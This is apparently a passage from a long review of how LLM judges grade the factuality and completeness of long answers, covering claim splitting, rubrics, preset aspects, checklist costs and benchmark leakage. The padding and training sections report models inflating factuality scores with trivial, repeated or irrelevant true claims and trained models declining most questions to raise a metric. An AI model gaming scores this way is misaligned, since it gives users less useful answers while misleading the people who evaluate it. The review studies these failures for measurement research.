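One of Zhang's examples asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. According to the reference, construction began on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch began only on 26 October 1928. The candidate answer gives just the 1923 date. When Opus 4.6 listed the claims in the answer, it found only that date, which the reference supports, so it labeled the answer "supported". When it listed the claims in the reference instead, it found that the arch date was missing from the answer and chose "partially supported". The whole-response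 judge also detected the omission.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the rubric includes completeness and the main candidate-side prompt doesn't. Zhang also tried a candidate-side prompt with both criteria, factual accuracy and completeness. On 50 ASQA rows, Opus 4.6 stayed at 78% with this prompt, while three versions of the rubric scored 88% to 94%. Changing the maximum length of the judge's output didn't change the ranking either.

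The form the judge fills in may matter as much as the instruction to split the answer. The candidate-side form has fields for supported and unsupported claims, while the whole-response form has a field for unsupported or missing points. Zhang gave the whole-response judge the candidate-side form but still told it not to split the answer. On the same 50 rows, accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1, close to the candidate-side results of 78% and 58%. Much of the rubric's advantage may therefore come from giving the judge a place to note what is missing.

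Omissions aren't an issue on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference. There, splitting the candidate answer was at least as accurate as the rubric for every judge (96.3% to 97.8%, against 93.0% to 97.0%), and clearly more accurate for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. In one example, the question is which side of the road people have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, and the candidate answer is "the right side". Opus 4.6 labeled this unsupported when it checked the claim separately, but partially supported when it applied the rubric. Zhang hypothesizes that checking claim by claim helps a judge notice contradictions.

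On ASQA, making both lists was less accurate than splitting the reference alone. The two-sided design recognized 52% to 80% of the half answers, compared with 74.5% to 95% for the reference-only design, and used 71% to 74% more tokens than the rubric. A long list of supported claims may make an answer look more complete than it is, though Zhang didn't test this.

### When is an answer incomplete?

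Zhang's supported answers mainly test whether a judge accepts an exact copy of the reference, while a real answer would use different words. The partial answers are halves of the reference, so a reference-side judge performs almost the same check that produced the labels. Zhang therefore treats that judge's high scores as evidence that it enforces completeness, not that it is better at judging facts.

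A person may apply a looser standard than the one used for the original labels. Zhang labeled 60 rows by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them half answers from ASQA. One question asks when the states ratified the 13th Amendment, and the candidate answer is December 6, 1865. The reference also covers the amendment's passage earlier that year, so the original label is "partially supported". Zhang considered the answer supported because it answers the question.

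This change reversed the order of the designs. The table shows how many of the 60 rows each judge got right under the two sets of labels.

| Judge | Labels | Candidate-side | Whole-response | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Original | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| | Zhang's own | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Original | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| | Zhang's own | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Original | 48 | 50 | 55 |
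| | Zhang's own | 55 | 53 | 52 |

Under Zhang's own labels, the candidate-side design leads the rubric by only one or two rows. There was only one annotator, who may have seen the judges' verdicts beforehand. The exercise can't establish which design people would prefer, but it shows that the preference depends on whether "supported" means correct or complete.

Zhang also tried model-written answers, having Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answer 50 ASQA questions. Zhang labeled the 100 full answers supported, without checking that they were complete, and labeled shortened versions partially supported. The reference-side judges flagged most of the full answers as incomplete and accepted 19% to 36%, while the whole-response judges accepted 30% to 74%.

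It isn't clear which judges were right, because a good answer can easily leave out something in an ASQA reference. The shortened versions are unreliable too, because the program that made them left 25 of the 100 answers unchanged apart from an added period. Labeling every row "supported" would have matched Zhang's labels 50% of the time, more often than Opus 4.6 did with any of the three designs tested. These labels are too noisy to rank the designs, but the low acceptance rate is a warning for anyone who uses a detailed reference with an open question.

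### Does the result hold for preset aspects?

When a question names the aspects an answer should cover, there is much less disagreement about whether the answer is complete. The question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge doesn't ask about the arch, so a reader can reasonably accept an answer without it, but an answer that omits a named aspect is incomplete by either standard. The strict standard, under which splitting the reference did so well, therefore suits questions with named aspects better than it suits ASQA's questions.

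Within an aspect, UNCLE accepts a partial answer, such as "Joel Silver" for a film with four producers. A reference-side judge following Zhang's prompt would probably list all four and find three missing. An evaluator who wants to accept partial answers has to say so in the prompt.

The gain in accuracy may also be smaller than on ASQA. ASQA's references are prose, so the judge has to find the separate facts before it can check them. QAMPARI's references are already lists, and the whole-response rubric was right on 99.3% to 99.8% of its rows. Splitting the reference did about equally well, at 99.5% to 99.8%, but used 63% to 69% more tokens. Gold answers for preset aspects are also a list, so a whole-response judge that sees the list might detect a missing distribution format just as reliably. The main benefit of grading by aspect would then be the separate verdicts.

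Zhang's test scored only the overall label, not the lists of covered and missing claims, so it doesn't show how accurate those separate verdicts are. A judge could be right that something was missing but name the wrong thing. The evidence on individual aspects comes from direct checks by annotators, such as those by Yang and colleagues.

The test also has no candidate answer that covers the whole reference and then adds a false statement, like the one about the director in the invented paragraph. The reference-side prompt includes no instruction to look for such additions. The reference-side judges did well on TruthfulQA because its misconceptions directly contradict the reference.

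Checking precision and recall in separate steps may work better than asking for both lists in one prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes one such method, DeCE (Yu and colleagues, 2025), which agreed with experts more closely than a single overall score did.

### Checklists and overall ratings

More research addresses a related question, whether judges should answer a list of yes-or-no questions or give an overall rating. Mallinar and colleagues (2026), whose work the survey summarizes, broke rating scales into yes-or-no criteria and kept only those relevant to each question. Raters then agreed significantly more often. Cook and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit when they gave human evaluators a checklist for each instruction.

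But raters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. If a checklist for a film covers the distribution format but not the director, two raters can agree on every item and both miss a wrong director. According to the survey, explicit criteria make judges more accurate on ordinary samples but less accurate on adversarial ones, which are designed to mislead the judge. The survey's suggested explanation is that a list of what to check also lets the judge ignore everything else.

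Judging with a poor list of criteria can be less accurate than judging with none. Shen and colleagues (2026), also cited in the survey, tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges. Its accuracy was 55.6% without written criteria and 42.9% with criteria that a model had generated without quality control. In another study cited in the survey, which used 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written criteria with human ones improved accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written criteria tended to cover surface features such as format and length and to miss essential requirements that the question left unstated. These studies cover many kinds of quality, so the figures don't transfer directly to factual aspects, but they suggest that a judge's accuracy depends both on whether evaluators use a list and on how well they choose it.

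The survey cites Zhang as evidence that splitting is not always better, and concludes that splitting can make omissions harder to detect. This matches the candidate-side result but not the reference-side one. GAMUT's checks, for example, are mostly items a complete answer should contain, so a judge that follows them is prompted to look for omissions.

Another weakness of checklists is that longer answers have more chances to satisfy the items. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by physicians, has this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts HealthBench scores for length, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding the same amount for every 500 below.

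| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The adjustment reverses the order of the two models. With named aspects the problem is smaller, because every model is told which six things to include and adding more doesn't raise its score. But rambling doesn't lower the score either, unless the evaluators add their own penalty.

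### What claim-by-claim checking costs

Zhang's designs all use one call to the judge, so their average token use differs by a few hundred at most. Claim-based methods that search the web cost far more to run. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VERIFASTSCORE* that, for a typical response with 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, runs 23 searches and makes 23 more model calls to check the claims. This takes about 100 seconds.

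Their own method reduces this to one call per response. It searches for each sentence instead of each claim, then gives all the results and the full response to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they trained on VeriScore's output. The model then lists and labels the claims. The average time falls from about 104 seconds to 23, a speedup of about 4.5 times. The paper reports 6.6, perhaps because it averages the ratios for individual responses.

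VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 across responses and 0.94 across 12 language models. Agreement on individual claims was weaker. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave 17.6% a different label and missed 15%. It is therefore a safer replacement for VeriScore when ranking models than when finding errors in a particular answer.

VeriScore itself makes mistakes, so agreement with it is weak evidence of accuracy. The first author also checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand and found 8.5% of the labels wrong, mostly because the model accepted unsupported claims. The model also missed claims in 29% of the 21 responses. In half of those cases it extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so giving a judge the whole text doesn't guarantee that it attends to all of it.

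GPT-4o, without special training, did poorly when working in one pass. With three examples in its prompt, it reached a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore and found no claims in about 29% of the responses. Rajendhran and colleagues also tried to train a model to give the score directly, without listing claims, but abandoned this because its accuracy was 75% on the training data and only 45% on new data. This is some evidence against whole-response scoring, but that model had to predict a claim-based number from noisy search results. Zhang's whole-response judges had an easier task, since they had a reference answer and only three labels to choose from.

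*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work of checking claims in a different way. It extracts claims from many sentences at once, accepts the model's own verdict on a claim if the model is confident enough, and searches the web only for the remaining claims. The paper compares five methods on 400 long answers, using the same language model throughout. The score is a version of F1@K in which K is the number of claims human annotators found in each answer.

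| Method | Tokens per answer | Score (human annotators: 0.792) |
|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 4,480 | 0.987 |
| FaStfact | 5,615 | 0.780 |
| ExpertQA | 7,893 | 0.919 |
| VeriScore | 22,848 | 0.899 |
| SAFE | 49,622 | 0.960 |

SAFE used almost nine times as many tokens as FaStfact, partly because it makes separate calls to revise claims and test their relevance, yet its score was much further from the human score. More checking therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better result. In one answer that Wan and colleagues examined, 39 of the 57 claims were faulty. They also found that FaStfact's number of claims was closest to the human count when it read at least 28 sentences at a time or the whole response, which also took fewer tokens than splitting the response into smaller pieces.

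FaStfact is less accurate than the table suggests, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. It scored biographies at 0.677 where the annotators' score was 0.522, and answers from HelloBench, a collection of open questions and writing tasks, at 0.774 where theirs was 0.889. The average gap across the five collections of questions, ignoring direction, was about 0.07 rather than 0.012. The paper counts how many claims the annotators removed, added or revised, so they seem to have worked from FaStfact's list, which would favor FaStfact. In the comparison with ElementCheck, FaStfact was less accurate than VeriScore.

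Preset aspects avoid most of this work because the gold answers already exist. UNCLE uses one judge call per paragraph and no searches. A whole-response judge with the same gold answers would also need one call per paragraph, and would save only some output. Building and reviewing the list of aspects takes more work than the judging, but evaluators do it only once, however many models they test.

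### How the laboratories grade

AI companies publish accuracy figures in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on closed-book factual questions, which the model must answer from memory. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net accuracy was slightly lower. Each answer gets a single verdict, which suits short answers. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also reports separate tests for false premises and for hallucinations about the input.

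OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates for long answers both by claim and by response. An LLM judge with web access looked for errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5's fast version had a 26% lower share of claims with any error than GPT-4o, and a 44% lower share of responses with at least one major error. Human checkers agreed with the judge on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the humans did.

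For biographies and other long answers to public prompts, the same card reports errors by claim. The model o3 listed the claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten, with the original prompt and the full response included. This preserves context that claims lose in isolation and takes fewer calls than checking each claim separately.

The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, reports factual errors by response. It uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and gives the share of the new model's responses that contain any error. A longer answer has more chances to fail this test, but the section on hallucinations doesn't mention a length adjustment like the one for HealthBench. It also doesn't describe the grader, whereas the GPT-5 card includes the exact grading prompts for its public tests. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike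 Hardy, told Fortune that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026).

OpenAI may still report claim-level figures despite the change. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a secondary source, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance.

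The Astra card also reports how often the model repeats the error that the user flagged. This resembles a preset aspect, because the evaluators know before the model answers which fact they will look for. But it covers only the flagged error in each conversation, and a model can avoid repeating it by leaving the fact out.

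## What can an answer get wrong and still score well?

The invented paragraph about *V for Vendetta* names James Cameron as the director. Under UNCLE's rules this error doesn't lower the score, because the director isn't one of the six aspects in the question. Naming the wrong lead actress as well wouldn't change the score either. Another question about the same film may well ask for the director, but the grader would check the name only in that question's answer.

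### Errors outside the list

A more elaborate checklist can leave the same gap. Chen and colleagues explain that when one of GAMUT's checks requires at least two dishes from a list of seven, naming a dish outside the list neither helps nor hurts the score. An unsuitable dish would therefore seem to lower the score only if it contradicts another check.

Checking the answer's own claims too would catch the false director, but it can't replace the list because it overlooks omissions, as Zhang found. It also costs much more than grading against stored values, for which Yang and colleagues paid $0.46 per 100 answers, less than half a cent each. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* compares the cost of two open claim-checking methods with that of its own method, which uses a checklist of facts and a separate score for truthfulness and makes no searches. The table gives averages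 per answer.

| Method | Searches | Input tokens | Time, one step at a time | Time, steps in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 52 | about 56,000 | 198 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| VeriScore | 33 | about 335,000 | 235 seconds | 10.9 seconds |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0 | about 1,500 | 57 seconds | 2.0 seconds |

Running the steps in parallel removes most of the waiting but none of the searches or tokens.

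An evaluator with preset aspects could avoid much of this work by running searches only for claims that match none of them. Five of the six claims in the invented answer concern the running time, the language, the designer or the producers, so only the claim about Cameron needs a search. This would save less work when a model adds a lot of material nobody requested.

Jafari and colleagues combine precision and recall into one score by taking their harmonic mean. Four of the invented answer's six claims are true, and it gets three of the six aspects right, so its precision is 67%, its recall is 50% and its combined score is 57%. Without the sentence that falsely names Cameron as director, precision would be 80% and the combined score 62%. The combined score therefore penalizes the false director, but it counts the wrong running time twice, once as a false claim and once as a missed aspect.

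A combined score can also hide large differences between models. On LongFact prompts, Qwen2.5 7B had a precision of 36.5% and a recall of 34.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 28.6% and 44.4%. Their combined scores were almost equal, at 30.7% and 30.4%, although Gemini made about eight claims for every reference fact and Qwen about five. A reader mainly worried about false statements would choose differently from one mainly worried about missing facts. Reporting the aspect score and the share of false additional claims side by side is more informative than reporting a combined score.

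### True facts in a false relation

Natalie Portman won the Saturn Award for Best Actress for *V for Vendetta*. An answer that gave the award to another actress would still match the gold answer, which contains only the name of the award. An answer can also score well if it gets two aspects right but falsely claims that one caused the other.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test of such errors. In its opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, which shifts the blame to Amy even though every event in the retelling happened.

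The benchmark has 1,303 items, each based on a television transcript or a literary text with a summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program put the events in a new order. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new account, adding one event at a time under the instruction that each happened after the previous ones. The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

- shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order ÷ all pairs

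Eight events make 28 pairs. At the easy level, 80% to 90% of the pairs are reversed, so the story runs almost backwards. At the extreme level, only 5% to 15% are reversed, or two to four pairs. Annotators checked 200 of the rearranged accounts and found that at least 96% at each level had a different meaning from the original and at least 98% kept its events intact.

Zheng and colleagues then measured how often each method scored a correct summary above a rearranged one. Guessing would give 50%.

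| Method | Easy | Extreme | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, claim by claim | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than chance. It and the whole-text judge both used GPT-4o-mini, so the gap of almost 14 points between them comes from the method. FActScore splits the text into pieces, and the order of the pieces doesn't affect the score. The whole-text judge also did poorly, but stronger models than GPT-4o-mini may do better.

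DoveScore is the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as that octopuses have three hearts, and checks each one against the source. It then lists the correct events in the order of the source and in the order of the text, and compares the two lists:

- order score = 1 − shuffle degree
- DoveScore = share of facts that are events × share of events that are correct × order score + share of facts that are descriptive × share of descriptive facts that are correct

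Suppose a text contains eight events and two descriptive facts, all true, but 7 of the 28 pairs of events are in the wrong order. The order score is 0.75, so DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, while FActScore would be 1. DoveScore's average gain over the whole-text judge was only one point, and it did slightly worse at the extreme level. Beyond the truth of each fact, it checks only the order of events. If an answer claimed that the film won its award for its production design, sorting the events would not expose the error.

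An evaluator with a preset list can add relations to it, as GAMUT does with its checks on the order of steps. This works for relations that the evaluator foresees, such as who won the award. To check other relations, a judge has to read the whole paragraph.

### Two people in one biography

An answer can also score well when it mixes up facts about different people with the same name. Llama 2 13B wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936, but the one who died in 1970 was a different man, known for American football. The biography's FActScore is 100% because every claim in it is supported by one of the two men's Wikipedia pages.

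*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) tests how common this is, using 500 names that are each shared by several people in Wikipedia (4.6 on average). Each model received five retrieved passages, often about different people, and was asked to write a biography. The paper's metric, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks all the group's claims against only that page. Human annotators applied FActScore and D-FActScore to 100 biographies from each of three models, and the researchers also ran an automatic version on the same biographies.

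| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 95.3% | 86.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 95.8% | 88.5% |

The human labels put Llama above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore. Llama copied sentences from the passages more faithfully, but its paragraphs, which read as biographies of one person, combined facts about 1.7 people on average. Automatic scoring ranks the three models correctly on D-FActScore, but it shows Llama dropping only 9 points from FActScore to D-FActScore, compared with 16 under the human labels.

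Preset aspects handle this problem better than claim checking does, because all the gold answers belong to one entity. If the question is about the swimmer, the birth year of 1936 is correct and the death in 1970 is wrong. But the question has to specify which Dick Hanley it is about, because a model given only the name could write an accurate biography of the other man and be marked wrong on almost every aspect.

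Chiang and Lee do not try to detect false causal claims, such as the claim that the population of Tokyo is about 14 million because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. They point out that neither their metric nor earlier ones would penalize this sentence, since both halves are true.

### Padding

A model can raise a claim-based score by adding statements that are almost certain to be true. If a biography of Joe Biden repeats ten times that he is a human, it gains ten supported claims. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much such padding can raise a score. They wrote a few padded biographies by hand, some filled with trivial facts and others with repeated easy ones, and had Mistral 7B produce many more. They then trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write in each style.

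| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored far higher with trivial facts than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person to repeat it. In another experiment, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added padding. With enough of it, the falsified versions scored higher than the originals.

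Core is a filter between the splitting and the checking. It looks for the most informative set of claims in which no claim implies another. From "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission", it would keep only the longer claim. The measure of information is:

- weight of a claim = −log(probability of the claim, given a trivial statement such as "this person exists")

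With natural logarithms, a claim that is 95% likely on that basis has a weight of 0.05, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. Core also drops claims that follow directly from the trivial statements. The score is the share of the remaining claims that the evidence supports. As the table shows, the filter removes the benefit of padding and lowers the scores of ordinary biographies by only about four points. Scores for ordinary medical answers fell further, from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues also warn that other tricks may get past the filter.

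A fixed list needs no such filter, because ten sentences about Owen Paterson's work still cover only one aspect. But it encourages a different kind of poor answer. "132 minutes, English, Owen Paterson, Joel Silver, video on demand, Saturn Award for Best Actress" would get full marks under UNCLE's rules, although a reader wouldn't learn what the film is about. Keeping the aspects hidden would make this harder, but it would also make omissions ambiguous. Adding an overall rating of the answer's usefulness is simpler.

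### Training models on factuality scores

Padding matters mainly because developers also use factuality scores as rewards in training. Training tends to reinforce whatever raises the score most easily.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding precision alone made answers shorter and less detailed, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. Rewarding detail as well led to a different failure. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of their model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then supplied a large number of correct facts about immigration law. They therefore use a reward with three parts:

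- reward = supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported claims) + μ × preference

Here "preference" is 1 if an LLM judge finds the answer better than the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and overall quality. To make the reward fast enough for training, the researchers ran VeriScore's steps in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. Across six question sets, they report that precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported facts by 23%, with no loss of overall helpfulness.

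Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), however, rebuilt this training method and four others in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, and none fully reproduced its published results. They also applied each method to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the resulting models on the same four sets of questions. No method did significantly better than the untrained model, except in two results on long answers.

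In a smaller training run with a version of the three-part reward, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the average number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The run used a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so it is weak evidence against the full method. A more telling result is that 36% of the biographies from the model trained with this reward contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that still produced long answers.

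Of the methods, KnowRL and FAITH are the closest to grading by aspect, because they reward short answers that match a gold answer. On long questions, KnowRL's answers became long and imprecise, while FAITH's shrank to one word. Amatya and colleagues attribute the one-word answers to FAITH's training examples, which are short gold answers, and to a reward that accepts any answer contained in the gold answer. UNCLE has a similar rule for incomplete answers, so a model trained on it might learn to name only one producer.

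KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error. The published KnowRL model declines most questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its score there still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the metric leaves refusals out. UNCLE's factual accuracy has the same weakness if an evaluator reports it alone.

None of the five methods rewards a long answer for covering a preset list, so their results don't show whether training with that reward would produce bare lists of values. The results do suggest that a developer who trains on an aspect score should judge the outcome by a different measure.

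### Advice, causes and disputes

An answer that recommends ibuprofen to someone with a stomach ulcer could match the gold answer for "possible treatments" and still be harmful. A triple can record that ibuprofen treats pain, but it can't easily record whether a particular person should take it.

UNCLE's questions about diseases ask for things like the time of discovery, symptoms, examinations and possible treatments. Real patients' questions call for a different kind of answer. For *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply, and had a language model expand the doctors' replies into the style of a chatbot. The expanded answers are full of conditions ("If the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor"), instructions, sympathy and remarks that depend on the case, such as "Ice is good for this situation".

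Claim-based methods designed for biographies handle such text badly. One answer said that if the tests were rare, the doctors might recommend a specialist. FActScore's splitter turned the condition into a claim that the tests were rare. Two annotators labeled all the claims from three answers, a very small sample, and counted a claim as valid if it was complete, faithful to the answer and possible to check.

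| Splitter | Claims per answer (300 answers) | Valid claims (3 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 |

MedScore is the researchers' own splitter, with instructions and examples for medical text. It keeps a condition in the same claim as the advice that depends on it. VeriScore extracted few claims, and nearly all of them were sound, but it extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers. Core removed about 40% of MedScore's claims, but the share of valid claims in the small sample barely changed, from 71.8% to 73.1%.

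The scores depended heavily on the splitter and on what the claims were compared with. The table shows the average share of claims that the checker accepted.

| Splitter | GPT-4o's own knowledge | A medical model's own knowledge | The doctor's reply | Medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32.0% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 70.5% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 81.9% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 65.2% |

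The same answers score anywhere from 32% to 95%, depending on how they are checked. The higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The medical model accepted many claims that nobody could check, and checking against the doctor's reply "confirmed" statements such as that the doctor had spoken to a colleague. The low scores are doubtful too, because the search often failed to find a relevant passage in the medical literature.

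Better splitting doesn't reveal what an answer omits, which may be what matters most to a patient. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect missing information, such as a warning to seek urgent care. A list of what the answer should include can, if someone who understands the case writes it. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench work this way, but they cost far more than a query to Wikidata and apply to one conversation instead of a whole class of diseases.

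Disputed matters, like causes and explanations, are hard to record as stored values. If the knowledge base stores only one side's value, an answer that gives the other side's is marked wrong, but if it stores both, an answer can give either one without mentioning the dispute. An evaluator who wants answers to mention the dispute has to make it a separate aspect.

### Public gold answers and well-documented entities

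UNCLE has a public project page on GitHub, and its gold answers come from Wikidata, which anyone can download, so a model may have seen the facts or the benchmark itself in training. Learning the running time of *V for Vendetta* from an encyclopedia is legitimate, because the benchmark is meant to measure factual knowledge. But if a model learned the benchmark's own questions and answers, its score will overstate its knowledge of other films. Yang and colleagues report no test that would distinguish the two cases.

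The leak could distort the known-to-correct rate as well as accuracy. A model that had memorized the short questions and their gold answers would appear to know more aspects. If it couldn't use the same facts in a paragraph, the leak would lower this rate for its paragraphs.

One way to test for a leak is to write new questions about films and people that are not in the benchmark but are similarly prominent, and compare the scores. A much higher score on the published questions would suggest a leak. A model that repeats a benchmark's wrong gold answer may have seen the benchmark, but it could also have picked up the mistake from Wikidata. Resampling entities and properties for each evaluation, as KGHaluBench can, makes memorized answers less useful.

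Scores also depend on which entities are tested. Yang and colleagues included entities with few Wikidata properties, but questions can cover a common property only if Wikidata stores a value for it. UNCLE averages about 19 gold answers per entity, while a person with only five usable properties could supply at most five and would count for little in a pooled score. Someone with no Wikidata entry can't appear at all. If models are less accurate about people with little or no Wikidata coverage, as seems likely, UNCLE's accuracy figures are too high for them.

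Jiang and colleagues built a more balanced sample. They sorted people into four levels of prominence, based on how often a person appears in a large body of text or how many views their Wikipedia page gets, and into four groups of world regions. They drew equally from all 16 combinations, for 1,024 people in total. An evaluator can use such a sample to report accuracy separately for rare and well-known people. However, the sample includes only people with a Wikipedia page, and it leaves out ambiguous names, which excludes both people named Dick Hanley.
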